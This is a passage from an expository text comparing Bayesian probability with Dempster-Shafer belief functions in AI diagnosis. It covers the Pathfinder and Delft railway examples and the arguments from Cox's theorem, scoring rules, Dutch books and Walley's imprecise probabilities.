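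| Method | Pathologist's rating | Same diagnosis as the pathologist's probabilities implied | Extra risk from errors, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

The naive method's errors were about as bad for a patient as an additional 1 in 100 chance of death. The difference was statistically significant despite the small number of cases. It also contradicted a view Heckerman had heard at several workshops, that the choice of method hardly matters in large systems.

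The test is weak evidence about Dempster-Shafer theory, though, because the naive method coded the observations badly. An irrelevant observation should leave a disease with a prior probability of 0.1 at 0.1, but the method assigns the disease a mass of 0.1 each time, so ten such observations raise the belief to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. An observation that rules the disease out gives it a mass of 0, which leaves the belief unchanged instead of reducing it to zero. Heckerman identified both faults, suspected that the missing negative evidence did more damage, and presented the method as a warning to other novices.

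Dempster's rule would have reproduced the simple Bayes results exactly if the experiment had used a single frame for all 51 diseases and masses whose contours matched the likelihoods. The experiment measured the damage from treating posterior probabilities as independent evidence. One pathologist supplied the program's knowledge, the correct answers and the judgments of how serious each error was, and Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields.

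The result influenced the program. Heckerman (2019) recalls in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that the pathologist then reassessed the entire table of probabilities for simple Bayes, paying particular attention to unlikely events. This became the next version, Pathfinder III.

### The Delft railway example

Verbert and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared the two approaches on a diagnosis problem with incomplete knowledge. A railway uses an electric current in the rails to detect whether a section of track is free. If the current is too weak, the section appears occupied and trains wait unnecessarily. The engineers want to know whether the cause is a defect in the rail or an electrical disturbance.

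The two clues are how the fault develops over time and whether nearby sections show it too. A rail defect develops exponentially with probability 0.85 and never affects other sections. An electrical disturbance is always abrupt or intermittent, and with probability 0.7 it also affects other sections of the same track. One observer gives 0.3 to "intermittent" and 0.7 to "not intermittent", another is certain that the fault is abrupt or intermittent, and a third report supports "same track" to degree 0.8. Nobody knows how common the two causes are.

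Verbert and colleagues divided every unassigned probability equally in the Bayesian network and left it uncommitted in the belief functions. The Bayesian network gave an electrical disturbance a probability of 0.983, while the belief functions gave it a belief of 0.97, with 0.03 uncommitted.

Verbert and colleagues then changed one rule, so that an electrical disturbance is always intermittent. The Bayesian probability changed only slightly, to 0.985. The belief functions now assigned 0.718 to an electrical disturbance, 0.052 to a rail defect and 0.207 to conflict, and left 0.022 uncommitted. They saw the conflict as useful information, since it might mean that one report was unreliable or that the real fault was not on the list.

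The conflict is much larger than 0.207. The calculation rescales the masses after combining the evidence about time, which removes a conflict of 0.595, but does not rescale them after that. Without the early rescaling, the total conflict is 0.679. Rescaling at both stages would give a belief of 0.907 in an electrical disturbance, much closer to the Bayesian figure.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how they translated the first observer's report. For the Bayesian network, they divided the 0.7 on "not intermittent" among three patterns (linear, exponential and abrupt), giving each about 0.23. Once the second observer had ruled out the two gradual patterns, "intermittent" led "abrupt" by 9:7. In the belief functions, the whole 0.7 moved to "abrupt", which led by 7:3. If the Bayesian network instead uses the contours of the uncertain reports as likelihoods, the odds on an electrical disturbance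 fall from 66:1 to about 23:1. The belief functions' plausibilities imply 10:1, and the rest of the difference comes from dividing the unassigned probabilities in the rules. The earlier results for the friend-or-foe sensors and the robot maps were also sensitive to translation.

Verbert and colleagues also rated the frameworks on several criteria, using judgement rather than measurement. They preferred the Bayesian framework for reasoning from causes to symptoms and back, speed, clarity and ease of revision. They preferred belief functions for handling incomplete information and for tasks such as fusing data, and thought the two equally suitable for making decisions. The railway example cannot show which method diagnoses faults more accurately, because it has no actual fault to compare the answers with. They left a test of diagnostic performance for later work.

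## Whether rational belief must be a probability

Neither the Pathfinder test nor the railway example settled which framework is better for reasoning. Some Bayesians thought no experiment was needed, because they had proofs that any rational degree of belief must obey the laws of probability. Each proof depends on premises about what a degree of belief is, and people who use belief functions reject at least one premise of each proof.

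### Cox's theorem

Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that AI researchers had no need for belief functions, certainty factors or fuzzy logic (a calculus for vague terms such as "tall"). He took probability to be a measure of belief given particular evidence, and thought it sufficient for all reasoning under uncertainty. His main support was a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which he summarised as six requirements on any measure of plausibility:

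- A real number represents the plausibility of a proposition.
- The two ends of the scale agree with logic.
- If new evidence slightly raises the plausibility of A, it slightly lowers that of not-A.
- The order of evaluation makes no difference.
- The evaluation uses all the available evidence where possible.
- Equivalent problems have the same plausibility.

Cox's proof turns such requirements into equations. Suppose the plausibility of "A and B" is a function F of the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. The two ways of building up "A and B and C" must give the same result, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). Under some technical conditions, the only solution is multiplication, up to a change of scale. Suppose also that the plausibility of not-A is a function S of the plausibility of A. Then S(S(x)) = x, because not-not-A is A. Together with the multiplication rule, this forces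 S(x) = 1 − x on a suitable scale.

Mass functions have no such S. In the running example, {W1} and {W1, W2} both have a belief of 0.3, but their complements have beliefs of 0.5 and 0.1, and no function can map 0.3 to both values.

The demand for a single number is also open to question. W1 has belief 0.3 and plausibility 0.5, while W2 has belief 0 and plausibility 0.6, so someone who uses both numbers need not say which world is more credible. Smets, however, assumes that a person can always compare their beliefs in two propositions, which makes belief a single real number. He calls this assumption "not so innocuous" because it rules out theories that use sets of distributions, such as Kyburg's.

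Cheeseman used a case from MYCIN to defend the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A sum to 1. MYCIN's developers had reported that an expert gave streptococcus a probability of 0.7 after three observations, but would not accept that the same observations supported "not streptococcus" to degree 0.3. Cheeseman argued that the conflict arose because the prior had been left out. If the prior is 0.01, the observations raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.01 to 0.7 and lower the probability of its negation from 0.99 to 0.3. They multiply the odds of streptococcus by 231, so they clearly support it.

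This answers the expert only because a prior exists. It does not help with Shafer's witness Betty, because Shafer denies that there is any relevant frequency of fallen trees.

### Lindley's scoring rules

Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, maintained that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. One of his arguments used scoring rules, which he had analysed in a 1982 article. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each stated degree of belief once the truth is known. A common one assigns (1 − x)² to a belief of x in a true proposition and x² to a belief of x in a false one, and adds up the penalties.

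The table applies this rule to Smets's murder case, with his beliefs in the first row and the Bayesian's in the second.

| Beliefs in "man" and "woman" | Penalty if a man did it | Penalty if a woman did it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0 | 0.090 | 1.490 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 |

The Bayesian receives a lower total penalty whoever the killer was. Lindley showed more generally that, for a wide class of scoring rules, unless some fixed transformation turns a person's numbers into probabilities, other numbers would have brought a lower total penalty in every case.

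The argument assumes that a degree of belief is a forecast, to be judged by its distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. For Smets, a belief of 0 in "woman" means that no evidence supports it, which can be correct even if the killer was a woman. If someone wanted to score him, he could announce his pignistic probabilities, which here are also 0.85 and 0.15. So the argument shows which numbers a person should announce when someone will score them, but not that these numbers are the person's beliefs.

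Lindley also issued a challenge, claiming that probability could do anything the alternatives could do, and do it better. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (Shafer, 1987), a companion article in the same journal issue, described belief functions as using probability "in a looser way". Shafer thought that Bayesian and belief-function arguments both need a design as well as numbers, and that the real difficulty was building systems that could design an argument.

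### Dutch books

The best-known argument that rational beliefs must follow the laws of probability is that people whose beliefs violate those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this argument to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing.

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a proposition is true, and a person's degree of belief in the proposition is the price at which they will buy or sell the ticket. With the beliefs in the running example, they would sell a ticket on W1 for 30 pence and a ticket on "W2 or W3" for 50 pence. One of the tickets has to pay out, so they collect 80 pence, pay £1 and lose 20 pence whichever proposition is true.

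In the Dutch book argument, people whose degrees of belief are not probabilities lose money because they buy and sell bets at the same price. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls this assumption the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. Someone with belief 0.3 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation, who buys at the belief but sells only at the plausibility, would charge 50 and 70 pence for tickets that pay £1 on each, and would make 20 pence after paying the winner.

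Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, call a person's betting coherent if the person accepts any bet that is certain to win, accepts or refuses a bet regardless of the size of the stakes, and accepts any two acceptable bets together. They admit that the condition on stakes is an idealisation, since someone who would risk one euro on an event would also have to risk a million. Coherent betting can never lead to a sure loss, but the person's prices are probabilities only if the highest price they would pay for a ticket on each event equals the lowest price at which they would sell it.

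Coherent prices need not form a belief function either. In Dalkey's example, one of three events will happen and none has a probability above 1/2. A cautious buyer would pay 50 pence for a ticket on any pair of events and nothing for a ticket on a single event, and no mass function matches these prices.

Kerkvliet and Meester rule out such prices with a further condition. In effect, it compares what bets guarantee to someone who knows only that the truth lies in some set, and it does this for every set. Three tickets, one on each pair, never guarantee more than one ticket on the whole frame plus one on each single event. The buyer values the second bundle at £1, so they should not pay £1.50 for the first. With this condition, the buying prices for tickets are exactly the belief functions. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) had already given a theorem of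 this kind.

The result answers the criticism that belief functions had no connection with behaviour. It does not justify Dempster's rule, which Kerkvliet and Meester leave out because they do not need it.

### Betting with the pignistic transform

Smets avoids the Dutch book by using the pignistic transform to turn beliefs into probabilities whenever a decision is due. A person's betting prices at any one moment are therefore probabilities, so no set of simultaneous bets can guarantee a loss.

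Smets derives the equal split in the pignistic transform from an example. Two friends toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy only one drink: coke, wine or beer. You know nothing about one friend's taste and are sure that the other wants beer. You could turn your beliefs about each friend into probabilities and average them, or you could average the two mass functions first. Smets requires both methods to give the same probabilities.

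Equal splitting gives beer a probability of 2/3 whether you average first or last, but the plausibility transform gives 1/2 if you average first and 2/3 if you average last. Smets requires that the order of averaging not matter, that relabelling the options not matter, and that impossible events get probability zero. Only equal splitting meets all three requirements.

The difficulty returns when someone bets both before and after receiving new evidence. Smets describes a broken circuit that came either from factory A, which paints its circuits green, or from factory B, which paints them white or pink. The initial belief in each factory is 0.5. A sensor reports that the circuit is not pink. Smets argues that colour has nothing to do with failure, so the belief in factory A should stay at 0.5, and Dempster conditioning leaves it there. But the pignistic probabilities before the report were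 0.5 for green and 0.25 each for white and pink. Conditioning those on "not pink" gives green, and therefore factory A, a probability of 2/3.

A bookmaker who knows that the sensor will report either "pink" or "not pink" can exploit the gap:

1. Before the report, sell Smets's bettor a ticket for 66 pence that pays £1 if the circuit is green, with a refund if it is pink.
2. At the same time, sell a ticket for 14 pence that pays 20 pence if the circuit is not pink.
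3. If the report is "not pink", buy a £1 ticket on green from the bettor for 51 pence.

The bettor values the three tickets at 67, 15 and 50 pence and so considers every trade favourable. They lose 14 pence if the circuit is pink and 9 pence otherwise. In *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books*, Snow (1998) argued that Smets's model is vulnerable to such sure losses.

In the circuit example, the bettor splits belief equally between white and pink to set the early prices, then abandons the split when the report arrives. If half of factory B's broken circuits are pink, "not pink" is evidence for factory A, and 2/3 is the correct probability for A. If nobody knows the share of pink ones, the compatible distributions give A any probability from 0.5 to 1.

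Dempster conditioning can produce much larger losses even without the pignistic transform. In an example from Walley, a process generates a number from 1 to 10,000. With probability 0.99 it draws the number uniformly, and with probability 0.01 an unknown mechanism supplies it. After the number is observed, Dempster's rule treats the whole 0.01 as if the unknown mechanism had been certain to produce that number, whereas a uniform draw had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it. The probability of a uniform draw therefore falls from 0.99 to just under 0.01, whatever the number is. Someone following the rule would pay 98 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the draw was uniform, and later sell it for a penny.

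Conditioning every compatible distribution instead gives an interval from just under 0.01 to 1. This is very wide, but it causes no sure loss.

A defender of Dempster's rule can reply that the bookmaker has to know in advance what the possible reports are and how the bettor will respond to each. Shafer made the same point about protocols when he rejected Pearl's sandwich principle. But this reply fails for both examples, because the sensor has only two possible reports and the process can only produce a number from 1 to 10,000.

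### Equal priors and the list of possibilities

Bayesians have trouble representing ignorance. Smets imagines a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one alarm means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard has never heard of either circuit, so equal priors give C1 a probability of 1/2 and D1 a probability of 1/3. The guard then learns that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. The two probabilities must now be equal, but nothing in the manual indicates which one to change.

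| | C1, from a list of two | D1, from a list of three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Vacuous mass function, belief to plausibility | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Pignistic transform of the vacuous mass function | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The vacuous mass function gives the same result for both lists. But a guard who has to bet faces the old problem again, as the last row shows. Smets accepts this, because he thinks betting prices may depend on the available bets as long as beliefs do not. If someone offers bets on both circuits at once, there is one list with three joint states, and each ticket costs 33 pence. That avoids a sure loss, but the price of a ticket on C1 drops from 50 to 33 pence because someone has started taking bets on D.

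Kerkvliet and Meester consider a man who claims to be a child's father. Calculations based on a DNA test often start with a fifty-fifty prior, although there is no evidence either way. Suppose the test result is 1,000 times as probable if he is the father as if he is not. The fifty-fifty prior then gives a 99.9 per cent probability that he is the father. If he were one of 100,000 equally likely candidates, the same result would give about 1 per cent.

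Cheeseman thought that regrouping the possibilities caused trouble only when the labels were meaningless. If all we know is that a ship is in the Atlantic, equal areas should have equal probabilities. Suppose the captain then receives an order to sail to a certain latitude, but interference garbles the number for everyone listening in. Once the ship has had time to get there, all latitudes should have equal probabilities instead.

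He also cited Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on what we take to be equally probable. If someone throws lines at the circle at random, shifting the circle slightly should not change the answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes showed that only the assumption behind 1/2 meets this condition.

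In both examples, knowledge of the physical situation determines which possibilities to treat alike. Cheeseman wrote that in complex cases there is no substitute for careful analysis of each problem, but the guard has no knowledge of the physical situation to analyse.

### How much evidence a probability rests on

A single probability also does not show whether it rests on thousands of observations or on none. Cheeseman accepted this and gave the example of a black box that prints decimal digits. Before it starts, the probability that the next digit will be 7 is 0.1. After 10,000 digits, with 1,000 of each numeral in no noticeable order, the probability is still 0.1, but further digits would now change it less.

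Cheeseman proposed expressing this with a second-order distribution, as Paaß did. If every set of digit frequencies is equally probable at the start, the standard deviation of the probability of a 7 is about 0.09, and observing the 10,000 digits reduces it to 0.003. As with the counts behind a Beta distribution, the spread matters when deciding whether to collect more data, but not for a single bet. He concluded that the number of figures needed depends on the question, and that the two Dempster-Shafer theory always calculates are sometimes too many and sometimes too few.

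A second-order distribution needs its own prior, so the problem of choosing equal possibilities recurs one level up. Bayesians can also use sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with several priors. In the streptococcus case, the observations multiply the odds by 231, so priors between 0.005 and 0.02 give posteriors between 0.54 and 0.83, which might be too wide a range for choosing a treatment. A second, independent set of observations of equal strength would narrow the range to between 0.996 and 0.999. Cheeseman was right that the exact prior matters little after extensive evidence, but one set of observations may not be extensive enough. The analyst can also report only the factor of 231 and let readers apply their own priors.

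### Walley's buying and selling prices

Walley rejected both the Bayesian requirement that probabilities be precise and the general use of Dempster's rule. His theory of coherent lower previsions starts from gambles, which are uncertain rewards. The lower prevision of a gamble is the highest price a person would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices between the two, the theory does not determine whether they should trade.

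He illustrated it with a football match in which someone judges that the home team probably won't win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and a draw more probable than a loss. Translated into bets, these judgements allow the probabilities of win, draw and loss to be any weighted average of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A win therefore has a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 1/2.

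A Bayesian has to choose one distribution. The popular principle of maximum entropy picks the most evenly spread one, which gives 1/3 to each result, just as it would have if the person had said nothing. Belief functions also fail, because matching the lower probabilities would require a mass of −1/12 on the whole frame, and masses cannot be negative.

Even the upper and lower probabilities leave out some of what the person believes. Suppose a gamble pays £1 for a win and costs £1 for a draw. The person should be willing to accept it for free, because they think a win is more probable than a draw. But the bounds on the individual results also allow a win to have probability 1/3 and a draw 1/2, which gives the gamble an expected loss of 17 pence. Walley therefore works with prices for all gambles instead of bounds on events.

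He regarded every belief function as a coherent set of buying prices and valued Shafer's methods for building one from simple pieces of evidence. But he saw no reason to use only belief functions, and he thought Dempster's rule was reliable only if the user had checked its independence assumptions. Two witnesses who never meet may be independent before they report. Once they have given detailed reports that agree, learning that one is correct makes the other more credible, so they are no longer independent.

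Walley also objected to the Bayesian ways of handling imprecision. Sensitivity analysis assumes that an exact but unknown probability exists, and he thought that in most problems none does. A second-order distribution over the football probabilities would give a single answer, but the choice of distribution would be arbitrary.

Walley's theory often gives vague conclusions. If we judge only that all penguins are birds and that at least 99.9 per cent of birds fly, the probability that a penguin flies can be anything from 0 to 1. Walley thought this correct, because penguins could be the exceptions. If we also judge that at least 1 per cent of birds are penguins, the lower limit rises to 0.9.

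Independence causes more difficulty. Suppose two witnesses, each with a credibility of 1/2, report two unrelated events, and someone is offered a ticket that pays £1 if both events happened or neither did. Dempster's rule gives a price of 25 pence for the ticket. One way of expressing independence in Walley's theory gives 33 pence, and taking every pair of independent probabilities that fits the reports gives 50 pence. Walley did not know which approach was best for practical use, and he said his method still needed efficient algorithms for large systems.

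### Positions since then

Some participants in the dispute never claimed that one calculus was enough. David Spiegelhalter, one of the two statisticians behind the Chest Clinic network, wrote in *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"* that probability was not appropriate for everything people call uncertainty. Dubois and Prade thought that probability could represent pure randomness but not total ignorance, and that possibility theory could represent total ignorance but not pure randomness.

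Kerkvliet and Meester use coherence conditions equivalent to Walley's and add a condition that picks out belief functions from the wider class of coherent prices. Walley had found the restriction to belief functions unjustified, and this gives a reason for it only to someone who accepts the added condition. Bjorndahl's 2025 logic keeps both a posterior probability and a belief function.

Looking back in 2016, Shafer regarded Walley's theory as different from his own because it compares evidence with a different kind of standard example. He had found the Bayesian arguments about coherence unpersuasive since he was a student, and he still treated both calculi as tools. The Bayesian John Pratt wrote in 1986 that it was "a waste of time" to try to justify departures from expected utility as coherent. The psychologist Amos Tversky, Shafer's collaborator, agreed with Shafer that such rhetoric went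 too far, but admitted that whenever he talked with Pratt's colleague Howard Raiffa, he agreed with him.
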